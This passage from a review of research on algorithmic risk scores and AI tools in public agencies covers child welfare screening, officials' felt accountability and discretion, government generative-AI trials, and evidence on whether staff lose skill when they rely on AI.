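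Some findings also changed between drafts. An earlier version reported that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced this result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody looked at the score, and removed those children from the analysis. They also found that a software error was behind an earlier finding that the score significantly narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children. The estimated gaps still narrowed after the correction, but the change could be due to chance.

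The paper's simulations suggest that staff who had the score did at least as well as the score would have done alone. The stronger claim in its summary is that the combination would outperform automation. The difference in harm to children wasn't statistically significant, but the simulation used assumptions that favoured the algorithm, so even a similar result supports keeping staff involved.

### What teams said when they saw the score

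Douglas County also filmed 52 team meetings soon after it introduced the tool, and Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of the 41 that were recorded properly. The meetings covered 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to the score. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score looked it up only after that discussion.

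Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the 1 to 20 range unhelpful. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score didn't favour either choice. The screen displayed the chance of removal at each score, which would have let them set a threshold, but they discussed only the score.

The teams took very high and very low scores more seriously, especially when these matched what they already thought. Team members would say such a score "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and move on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision. The Dutch police officers in the earlier experiment also trusted advice more when it matched their professional judgement.

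When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually attributed the disagreement to the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old events, or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, and had no information about the family's current situation. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. In another case, the team worried that a recent divorce might have led to heavy drinking, but the score was probably low because the only record was a drink-driving charge.

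Much of this was knowledge that the tool lacked. Caseworkers knew whether a family was already seeing a social worker, which parent the child was staying with and how far to trust the person who made the report. They were also right that the score didn't reflect the new allegation. But some of their explanations were guesses. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the material. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the Douglas tool didn't use criminal records. A team that explains away every unwelcome score will sometimes be right, but it's impossible to tell how often from the transcripts, because they don't record what happened to the children afterwards.

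Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports for which a high score changed the decision. One alleged physical abuse but lacked important details. The team had decided to screen it out, but after seeing a score of 16 they took the uncertainty more seriously and reversed the decision. The other alleged sexual abuse of a child whose family already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable about taking no further action, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open case to look into the new concerns. In a third discussion, the team worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score", so a score can also influence staff through how they expect their managers to respond to it.

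Caseworkers followed the procedure, looked up the scores and sometimes made a game of guessing them. They didn't oppose the tool on principle, and they didn't treat it as a threat to their authority, perhaps because it was new and rarely interfered with their work. Knowing that researchers were recording them may also have made them more careful to follow the rules or to give reasons for disagreeing.

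### How a score can matter without changing many minds

The tool seems to have had almost no influence in the transcripts, while the other Colorado trial suggests that a similar tool protected children from harm. Chance or differences between the counties might explain the contrast. But a score can also change which families a team investigates even if it rarely reverses a decision the team has already stated.

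It probably matters when a team sees the score. Douglas teams looked it up after reaching an initial view, so it could influence that case only by changing their minds. Teams in Grimon and Mills's study saw it before their main discussion, when it could still affect which questions they asked. If a score of 17 leads someone to ask what has changed since the last report, the team may reach a different decision without anyone following or overriding the tool's score. A transcript would show the question, but not whether the team would have asked it without seeing the score.

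A rough calculation suggests that visible changes of mind can't account for the whole effect. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score group had about 2,300 children, and about 20 fewer of them than expected suffered the most extreme harm. If half of the 207 Douglas reports came with a score, the two reversals were about 2% of decisions. The same rate in the trial's score group, in the other county, would mean about 47 children. More than four in ten of them would have had to be heading for extreme harm that an investigation then prevented, which is hard to believe when only 1.5% of the control group suffered such harm. Either the score influenced many more decisions before anyone stated them, or the true effect on extreme harm was smaller than the estimate.

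Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions, and took this as further evidence that scores seldom led teams to reconsider. But a score can improve decisions without creating such a link. For example, a team might receive 100 reports with high scores and 100 with low scores, and investigate 30 from each group. Without the scores, its 60 visits reach 10 children in danger. With them, it asks better questions and reaches 15, but still investigates 30 reports from each group, so high-scoring children are no more likely to get a visit than before. Grimon and Mills found roughly this pattern in their trial.

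In such cases staff keep most of the real authority over individual decisions, while the tool's designers gain some influence over what staff pay attention to. An override rate would not measure that influence.

Scores can also change decisions more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. The score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and there was no evidence that it widened racial gaps. The fall in reports could partly reflect the extra placements, since relatives and neighbours have less chance to report problems at home once a child no longer lives there.

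## What officials say about their discretion and responsibility

Researchers have used surveys and interviews to ask officials whether they felt free to reject a recommendation and whether they expected to answer for the result. Decision records can show that an official followed a recommendation, but not what she felt or expected. Researchers call an official's expectation of having to answer for a decision "felt accountability". It matters because someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to check the advice behind it.

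### Two experiments on felt accountability

Deng and Sun (2024), in *How does the usage of artificial intelligence affect felt administrative accountability*, report a survey experiment with 190 Chinese traffic police officers, which compared answers within one group and had no separate control group. Using AI made the officers feel less accountable. Based on their statistical analysis, Deng and Sun attribute this to perceived discretion. Officers thought AI left them less room to choose, and those who saw less room felt less accountable.

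A different team, Xiao and colleagues (2026), reached much the same result in *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation*, an experiment with 399 respondents and four versions of a vignette. It divided felt accountability into three parts: whether people expect to have to explain themselves, whether they think the person or body asking has a right to ask, and whether they think it knows enough to judge the answer. AI assistance mainly reduced people's expectation of having to explain themselves. The experiment also looked at gender representation, because some scholars expect officials to feel more responsible towards citizens who resemble them. Representation unexpectedly made the fall in accountability worse.

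The evidence that AI support reduces felt accountability is stronger than the evidence that it does so by reducing discretion. Researchers can randomly assign respondents to read about an AI system, but not to feel that they have less discretion. Respondents who think of the AI as sharing the work might report less discretion and less accountability without one causing the other. To test whether discretion is the cause, an experimenter could tell half the officers that they may reject the AI's output without giving a reason. If it is, felt accountability should fall less in that half.

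Officials who feel less accountable could also be right, since someone with little influence over a decision has good reason to feel less responsible for it. The danger is that the law and the agency still treat the official as the person who decided, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, while the system's designers don't expect to answer for individual cases either. Neither experiment shows that officials who felt less accountable checked real cases less carefully.

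### Dutch inspectors and a system that issued verdicts

*Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) reports a survey of inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, whose work takes them to places such as slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms. In 2018 the authority began introducing software called INSPECT, which combined the information it held with an inspector's observations and produced a verdict on whether the business had complied. This could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

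Of 1,153 inspectors, 549 completed the survey that autumn, and 82 of them used INSPECT. Users reported slightly less discretion than non-users. The published figures imply a gap of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, after adjusting for how much each inspector believed in obeying rules. The result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069), though the researchers accepted it at a looser one.

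INSPECT users also described themselves as a little stricter about the rules (p = 0.044) and perhaps more inclined to consider the views of others, such as fellow inspectors (p = 0.065). They were no less likely to explain rules or weigh a business's circumstances. How much discretion inspectors felt they had did not explain any of these differences. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the software may influence inspectors directly, because filling in its fields draws their attention to rules and routines.

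The inspectors reported slightly less freedom, and the need for permission restricted them whether or not they felt it. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in concluding that there is no empirical evidence for curtailment, the view that software narrows officials' choices. The survey failed to support the narrower idea that software changes officials' behaviour by making them feel less free.

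The survey has other weaknesses. It measured perceived discretion with a single statement, that working with the authority's intervention policy "feels like a harness". The statement doesn't mention INSPECT, so an inspector could agree with it for reasons unrelated to the software. The inspectors described their own enforcement style, and nobody compared their answers with the fines they issued. The authority also didn't assign the software at random, so its users may have worked in areas that already had stricter rules. The minister stopped the project in April 2019 because of its cost and poor management, so it was no longer possible to see whether the differences would grow.

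The Chinese and Dutch results are compatible. Both suggest that officials perceive some loss of discretion, but the Chinese studies linked this loss to feelings of accountability, while the Dutch study tried to link it to behaviour. An official who feels less free may also feel less responsible, yet treat the people she deals with much as before.

### Interviews with people who work in children's services

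Interviews give a better idea than survey scales of how officials fit a tool into their work. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in the UK and the United States. One tool was a dashboard that flagged children who met fixed criteria, such as poor school attendance. Another produced a risk score for team meetings, and a third generated a two-page brief with a risk summary, a chronology and suggested help for the family.

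Snow sorted the 13 practitioners by how they described using their tool, placing some in more than one group. Nine said they combined it with their own judgement, five said it had no effect on their decisions, and one said they deferred to it. Five of the 13 were not using their tool, because it was optional or its launch was late, so their answers describe what they expected to do.

Some of those who combined the two used the tool to decide which cases to look at first, and others used it to check a decision they had already made. One said that a score of 20 on a case she had meant to close "makes me think again a little bit". Another knew that the dashboard's data were out of date, so she used it only to pick out children and gave partner organisations two weeks to gather current information before they met.

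Practitioners who ignored the AI tools often misunderstood them. Some thought the tools couldn't use observations from home visits, though both tools drew on case notes. But some had good reasons for distrust. One had gone to a school to discuss a child whom the dashboard had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. She had also complained repeatedly about old data and seen nothing change. A colleague whom managers had invited to help improve the data was content to use the same dashboard.

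The one practitioner who showed deference had first said that "even if a family had five flags, or no flags", this wouldn't guide her decision. When Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner knew from earlier contact and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once because five flags were "very significant". Snow notes that this may have been caution more than trust in the tool, because investigating is the safer choice for someone who works with children. Closing a case against her own judgement because of a low score would be clearer evidence of deference, but no interviewee described doing that.

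Seven of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement also showed what Snow considers bias. In one vignette, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor attendance, but a week earlier staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several practitioners said they would be more careful this time. Snow classifies this as giving too much weight to a memorable case, partly because the practitioners said they felt worried. Their caution could equally be sensible, because the recent mistake is some evidence that low ratings are unreliable for such children.

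Several practitioners were comfortable with a tool because it usually agreed with them. Selten and colleagues found that Dutch police officers also preferred tools that agreed with them. If people mostly consult a tool that confirms their views, they can sincerely say that they combine it with their own judgement even though it seldom affects their decisions.

### What Danish caseworkers wanted from AI

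In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller asked Danish caseworkers which decisions they would share with an algorithm. About 35 attended a workshop in 2019, though only nine or ten had worked in job centres. The group discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old unemployed parent with arthritis and early signs of depression, and then voted on four decisions.

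| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Offer a gentle start on an internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move the client to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Judging by these votes, asking for medical records looks like the best task to automate, but later interviews with job-centre staff suggested that automating it would be much harder. A client may take the request as a sign of distrust, which can damage a relationship the caseworker needs. Doctors may still be working out the diagnosis, or the client may have lost the job after a quarrel with the boss, in which case the caseworker shouldn't start with health.

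Flügge and colleagues say the votes contradicted the interviews, and they conclude that caseworkers can oversimplify their own work when they discuss it in the abstract. The answers may also differ partly because the workshop drew people from many services, while the interviews were with job-centre specialists. Either way, an agency that polled its staff to choose which tasks to automate could easily choose badly.

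The caseworkers also expected the system's advice to help them persuade other people, a use that theories of lost discretion tend to overlook. Managers have to approve the cost of medical reports, and caseworkers thought an algorithm's recommendation would help them get that approval. They thought it would also help persuade clients to accept a particular internship. Decision support could therefore give frontline officials more influence over managers and clients. One caseworker wanted to hear the system's advice but not have it archived, because "I am still the caseworker". That would let her cite the advice when it was useful and otherwise ignore it.

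Others, who had up to 50 clients each, were worried. Some feared that colleagues would accept easy suggestions without thinking or stop asking each other for help. One compared the technology to finding the way around Copenhagen by GPS and feared that "we will lose some of our professionalism". Only tests of what officials can do unaided would show whether this prediction about skill is right.

### What government trials of generative AI measured

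Governments have collected many more opinions from staff in trials of generative AI, mostly to find out whether it saves time. The UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. It reported in 2025 that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. In a 2024 trial by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, 69% of surveyed staff said Copilot made them faster and 61% said it improved the quality of their work.

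People may misjudge how much time AI saves them. In its Copilot trial, reported in 2025, the UK's Department for Business and Trade both surveyed staff and observed them doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Of those surveyed, 22% had noticed Copilot produce fabricated information.

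In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, compared summaries written by staff with summaries written by AI. Assessors who hadn't been told that AI had written some of them gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available marks and the AI's 47%. The AI was Llama 2, which is far weaker than current models, so the score is out of date. The method is still good because the assessors judged the summaries rather than how people felt about them.

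The Home Office's pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews is closer to casework. The department reported in 2025 that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. The department removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. In its later check, described above, 22% of summaries failed, with a margin of error from about 17% to 28% if the department chose them at random. The two checks may have used different standards, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the tool got worse.

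The minutes saved and the share of faulty summaries don't measure whether caseworkers made the right decisions. A caseworker might catch every fault, or might refuse someone because of an error in the summary. Taking faulty summaries out of a pilot also removes the cases that would show which of these happens. A better test would be to give the same claims to some caseworkers with the summary and to others with only the transcript, leave the faulty summaries in, and have experienced assessors review the decisions without knowing which group made them. *Justitia ex machina*, a study of appeals against traffic fines in the Netherlands, made a similar comparison inside a court between decisions made by an AI system, decisions made with its help, and decisions made without it.

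### From interpretation to verification

A caseworker who reads a summary of an asylum interview mostly has to check that it is right, rather than work out for herself what matters in the interview. Das and colleagues describe this as a shift from interpretation to verification, and found many tools in Canada's federal AI register that could cause it. These include CANChat, a chatbot that several departments have adopted or adapted, and a system that picks out "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Das and colleagues think such tools make officials' readings of cases more alike and narrow the range of views that go into a decision.

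This account of what summaries do is based on the register's descriptions of the software, not on observing officials use it. It is plausible, but nobody has measured the shift in these departments. The register is little help in checking it, because entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise its failures, and many don't mention that the output could be wrong.

The argument is convincing mainly because officials can catch a summary's misstatements much more easily than its omissions. If a summary gives the wrong date for an arrest and cites the page, an official can look it up and correct it. But if it omits a threat that the claimant mentioned once, the official would have to read the whole interview to notice, and the tool saves time largely by making that unnecessary.

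A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a claimant first says that soldiers came in March, then says there was still snow, and finally says he isn't sure of the month. A summary might reasonably record that soldiers came "in or around March", but the official reading it wouldn't see his hesitation. She might have taken that hesitation as a sign of honesty or of invention, and asylum claims often depend on the claimant's credibility.

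Case files can leave out important information. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied the informal categories that caseworkers in a Danish job centre used to make unemployed people fit the official ones. A summary tool that works from the file will miss any of this reasoning that caseworkers leave out of it, though an official who calls a colleague may hear it.

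*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports some measurements of a language model's errors. The researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system so long. Each family has a plan with agreed activities, such as learning to manage anger, and caseworkers write notes after every contact. The researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.1, to summarise each note and then judge from the summary whether the note showed work on an activity in the plan. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

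The model's labels matched the human reader's on 80% of notes in the shortest cases and 73% in the longest. It missed about 13% of the relevant notes in both groups. The published error rates imply that about 21% of the notes it marked as relevant in the shortest cases were irrelevant, compared with 35% in the longest. The model was therefore least reliable on the files of families with long, complicated histories, which a busy official would most want summarised.

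Some of the errors came from the set-up. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so the model often couldn't identify which parent a note was about. It also didn't recognise a hospital's initials or the number of a mental health form, but better instructions or a stronger model might fix that. The model had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so it was small enough to run on the researchers' own computers. Current models are much better.

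Even a tool that read the case notes perfectly would face other difficulties. In long cases the plan went out of date. If a parent came under house arrest and couldn't visit a child, caseworkers stopped writing about the planned visits and wrote about the new problem instead. A tool that tracked the plan would show little progress just when the caseworker was busiest. In another case, the plan was for the agency to find the parents a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. Moon and colleagues' partners at the agency said managers might not count this as work on the plan, while frontline staff might. Whoever writes the instructions for a summary tool has to settle such questions, often without noticing, and so takes over a little of the interpretation.

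Moon and colleagues tested the model but not caseworkers using it, so they can't say how many of its errors a caseworker would catch. A caseworker could easily reject the notes it wrongly marked as relevant after reading them, but would have to search the file to find the relevant notes it missed.

### Feeling less free and being less free

An official is less free if the rules allow fewer choices, if it is harder for her to depart from the advice, or if she sees less of the case. She will probably notice the first two. INSPECT users knew that they needed a supervisor's permission, and even they reported only a small loss of discretion. But a caseworker who reads a good summary may feel better informed and entirely free, because she doesn't know what the summary left out. Surveys of perceived discretion could therefore look reassuring while language-model tools gain influence over decisions.

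Officials can also feel constrained and still get the outcome they want. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2021) describes child welfare caseworkers who had so little autonomy that they could use their discretion only by gaming an algorithm. In a survey, they would report low discretion, and the agency's records would show them following the system, even though they had manipulated its result.

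How closely officials' accounts match decision records depends on what researchers ask. Officials' accounts of what stops them from rejecting advice match the records fairly well. Polish job-centre clerks said lack of time and fear of supervisors kept them from changing profiles, and they almost never changed one. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County said they made up for the tool's limitations, and their decisions are consistent with this but don't prove it.

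Officials are much less reliable about how much advice influences them, because they would have to know what they would have decided without it. Judges in Dane County usually agreed with the risk score's recommendation even when they hadn't seen it, so a judge who saw it and agreed could rarely tell whether it had made a difference. Snow's interviewees mostly said they would let a tool change their minds, but in the meetings that Eiermann and colleagues analysed, a high score visibly changed someone's mind only twice.

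These comparisons mostly use what one group said and what a different group decided. An agency could get better evidence by asking its own staff how often a tool changes their decisions, then hiding the tool's output in a random share of their cases. If officials who reported no influence decided differently when they could see the output, the agency would know not to rely on their reports.

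## Evidence on whether officials lose skill

An agency could test the fear of the Danish caseworkers who expected to lose some of their professionalism. It would measure how well officials decide cases without the tool, both before they get it and after they have used it for a year or two. It would also test similar officials who never had the tool at the same two times. Suppose unaided accuracy falls from 84% to 78% among the users and from 84% to 81% among the others, perhaps because the law became more complicated. Three points of the users' fall would probably have happened anyway, and the tool would account for the other three.

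That test would show whether officials had forgotten something they once knew. Officials who have always had the tool may never have learned to work without it. To find out, an agency would have to compare recruits trained with the tool to recruits trained without it. An agency can also lose expertise when experienced staff leave and nobody replaces them, even if the remaining staff keep their skills.

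A drop in accuracy when a tool is switched off isn't evidence of deskilling. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this drop the "tool-removal cost" and separates it from the effect of past use on later unaided work. Taking the chatbots away from the Los Angeles caseworkers on the first morning would have lowered their accuracy by about 21 points, before they could have lost any skill.

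Trattner proposes testing how well people who have used AI to check whether claims are true can later judge new claims without it. Researchers would compare them with people who had practised without AI and with people who had not practised. Both comparisons matter because using a tool might teach people more than doing nothing but less than doing the work themselves.

### What is known about public agencies

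There is no known measurement of this kind from a public agency. The closest research is based on observing officials at work. Gillingham and a co-author studied how child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, used four structured decision-making tools, none of which used AI. Staff didn't use the tools as the designers intended, and the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. The full title of a related paper, *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners*, includes the question of whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes".

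Watching staff work can show how they might stop learning, but not how much worse their decisions would be without the tools. The same limit applies to the earlier finding that newer child abuse screeners followed a risk score more closely than colleagues who had worked without one. The newer screeners may have learned less about judging reports for themselves, but researchers can't tell that from decisions made with the score available.

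The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* uses examples from US state and local government to argue that AI tools can devalue workers' skills. This is different from workers losing skill, since an employer can stop valuing a skill that its staff still have. The best evidence from measuring skill itself comes from other kinds of work.

### Doctors working without their usual help

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, which was about colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

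*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021. After its introduction, the centres used AI on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

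The study had no comparison group of doctors without AI, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

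Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their own searching may have worsened by more than the software could make up for. But busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection for everyone that winter. Detection fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's change could easily be chance, and the women's may partly be chance too, because a group with unusually good results in one period often has more ordinary results in the next.

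Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to AI became less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort, which a clinic could probably correct faster than a loss of skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

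| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors seems mostly to reflect which of them did more of the later examinations. These doctors were also about 17 months further into the study by then, and only a comparison group could show whether they would have improved more if they had never used AI.

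Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether, which also fits the idea that the effect was due to effort. But agencies seldom withdraw a tool completely. Officials are more likely to have help with most cases and none with a few, as the Polish doctors did, so a temporary lapse on the unaided cases could still matter.

A benefits assessor repeats similar work as often as these doctors do, but gets less feedback. A doctor can learn from laboratory results whether a growth was an adenoma, while an assessor may never learn whether an approved claim was valid. Colonoscopy also requires constant attention to a moving picture, whereas an assessor who loses concentration can reread the page. Trattner cites research on pilots that may be more relevant to desk work. It found that flying skills faded when pilots seldom used them, especially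 mental skills such as navigating and remembering procedures.

### Accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, 2018) studied a firm that stopped using its software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and equipment as they age. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the firm's accountants then couldn't do the task, which caused major problems for clients.

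*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same team, describes how this can happen. Relying on software makes staff and the organisation complacent. People pay less attention to what they are doing, make less effort to stay competent and check the output less carefully. Workers and managers can both fail to notice the loss of skill, presumably because the work still gets done as long as the software runs.

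This is only one firm, and some of its difficulties probably came from losing familiar software, since even a skilled accountant would struggle at first without it. The case can't establish how far anyone's ability fell, but it shows that an organisation can depend on a tool without knowing how much.

Fixed-asset accounting resembles the more mechanical part of a benefits official's job. In both, people repeat the same calculations under set rules, the figures are right or wrong, and clients complain about mistakes. It is much less like deciding whether a pay cut was "unreasonable", where there may be no single right answer and practice consists largely of weighing one case against others.

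### Learning with the answer to hand

AI may harm the skills of recruits more than those of veterans. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. A random half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 65%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

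Results varied with how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest and scored 39%. Seven people asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the seven may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a few months later.

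Finding errors in code is fairly similar to checking a draft decision, but programmers get much better feedback than officials. A faulty program often produces an error message, and Shen and Tamkin think the participants without AI learned by hitting errors and fixing them. A new official who misreads a rule gets no error message and may repeat the mistake until a supervisor or an appeal corrects it. Officials may therefore learn less from unaided casework than programmers do from unaided programming, in which case they would lose less learning by using an AI tool.

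Other experiments take the help away partway through. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these three problems, while those who had not solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. In a repeat with 585 participants, the researchers screened people before giving them AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

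The AI group would not have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes, but it had practised less that day. Some participants probably also lost interest when the help was removed, since they earned the same whatever they scored. An agency that tested its officials right after switching off a tool could mistake the same reaction for lost skill.

Two more trials had different results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after AI was removed and a modest benefit for less educated participants, though the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just done. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse afterwards without it. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

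All of these trials are short, but Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary students tracked over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell, so anyone who looked only at the homework marks would have seen no sign of a problem. Students chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this result. The study is still relevant because an official in the first year of the job is in much the same position as a student.

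### When losing a skill does little harm

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people, for example, would want Dutch grant officers to go back to estimating shopkeepers' incomes. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, argues that organisations have to let obsolete skills go if they want the benefits of automation, and that the trouble starts when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, told Scientific American that people should think about which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to hand over.

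Suppose a tool gets 95% of claims right but is unavailable 1% of the time, and staff who once got 85% right without it now get 70%. The lost skill lowers accuracy by 15 points on 1% of claims, or 0.15 points overall, which is far less than the tool adds. But staff also check the tool's work. If they used to catch half of its mistakes and now catch a fifth, wrong decisions rise from 2.5% of claims to 4%. That increase of 1.5 points is ten times the loss from the tool being unavailable. On this rough calculation, an agency could let staff forget how to do the whole job by hand as long as they could still spot a wrong answer. It is unclear whether people can keep one ability without the other, and Bainbridge's argument about practice is a reason to doubt it.

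Officials might also learn from AI tools. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but there is no clear evidence that they kept the gain. Trattner cites more encouraging results from experiments that changed how the AI gave its help. In one, people did the task better on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative than after seeing explanations that only justified the choice. In another, high-school students who had unrestricted AI help did worse at maths when they had to work alone, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this. An agency could ask for the same features in a casework tool, for instance by having officials record their own view before they see the recommendation.

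If officials keep the time they save, they might use it to practise on harder cases and become better at them. That would be the best outcome, but it needs the same kind of measurement as the feared loss of skill.

### Tracking what an institution can still do

In *AI's real danger is what it does well* (Social Europe, 2026), Šucha worries mainly that agencies will stop producing experts. Šucha argues that AI can most easily match the output of junior staff, so the jobs in which people learn judgement are cut first. The agency's output remains adequate for years, but when the system makes a serious mistake, too few people are left who could recognise it.

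The essay gives no staffing figures from public bodies to show that this is happening. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports a similar case in business, in which Ford has been rehiring engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong.

Šucha proposes that institutions regularly test what staff can do without AI and track the gap between their aided and unaided performance as a "dependency index". *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study that followed 10,419 competitive programmers, offers some support for such tests. Yao argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work with very different skills. Supervised contests that ban AI seem to reveal the difference in skill.

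Testing unaided work is a good idea, but the gap is the wrong number to track, as some invented scores show.

| | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Dependency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| The tool improves and staff stay the same | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Staff get worse, and so do their decisions with the tool | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The index measures how much worse staff perform without the tool, which helps an agency plan for outages. It is not a reliable measure of skill loss, because it can triple when nobody has lost any skill and stay the same when staff have lost a lot. To find out whether staff are losing skill, the agency should track their accuracy without the tool.

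Šucha also wants institutions to firmly separate the tasks that AI may take over from the judgement it must not replace. The essay is about advising governments on science, and it lists triage as a safe task and drafting options for a minister as an unsafe one. In child protection, triage determines which families get a visit, so an agency there could hardly treat it as routine, and each agency would have to decide for itself which tasks are safe.

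### A test for a benefits office

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests giving teams a checking tool in random order, so that teams still waiting for it can be compared with teams that already have it. A benefits office could run a workable test this way.

Before any team got the tool, every official would decide 20 closed claims without help. Every six months, all officials would spend a week working unaided on live claims, with a senior colleague checking each decision before it went out. That week they would also decide 20 new test claims, half on Monday and half on Friday. If officials with the tool did badly on Monday but caught up with the other teams by Friday, they were probably rusty or annoyed. If they were still behind on Friday, they had more likely lost skill that takes longer to rebuild.

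Some of the test files should include a draft decision, and some of those drafts should contain a planted mistake, such as a misread rule or a missing fact. This would measure how well officials catch errors, which the calculation above suggests is the more valuable skill. The planted mistakes must stay out of live claims.

Two experienced adjudicators from another office would review the answers without knowing who wrote them or which teams had the tool. They would mark the outcome where the law gives one right answer. For a question like the "unreasonable" pay cut, they would instead mark whether the official found the relevant facts and gave lawful reasons.

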